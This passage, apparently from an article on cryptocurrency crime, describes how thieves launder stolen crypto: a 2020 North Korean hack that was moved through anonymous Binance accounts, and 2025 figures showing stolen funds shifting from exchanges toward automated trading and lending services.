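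Thieves needed fewer helpers when exchanges did not check customers' identities. In September 2020, North Korean hackers took $5.4 million from a small Slovakian exchange. Within hours they had opened at least two dozen anonymous accounts at Binance, according to Reuters' *How crypto giant Binance became a hub for hackers*. Reuters calculated that criminals laundered at least $2.35 billion through Binance over five years.

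Thieves sent 7 percent of the stolen money directly to exchanges in the second half of 2025, down from 15 percent in the first half. Global Ledger stresses the steeper fall in the amount, from $453 million to $77 million, but that is partly because thieves stole much less in the second half. Over the same period, the amount they sent through automated trading and lending services, which generally do not check identities, rose from $170 million to $732 million. Exchanges had become less attractive to thieves, but mostly as a first stop. Someone still has to buy the tokens at the end, and a broker who buys them can resell them through an exchange account in another person's name.
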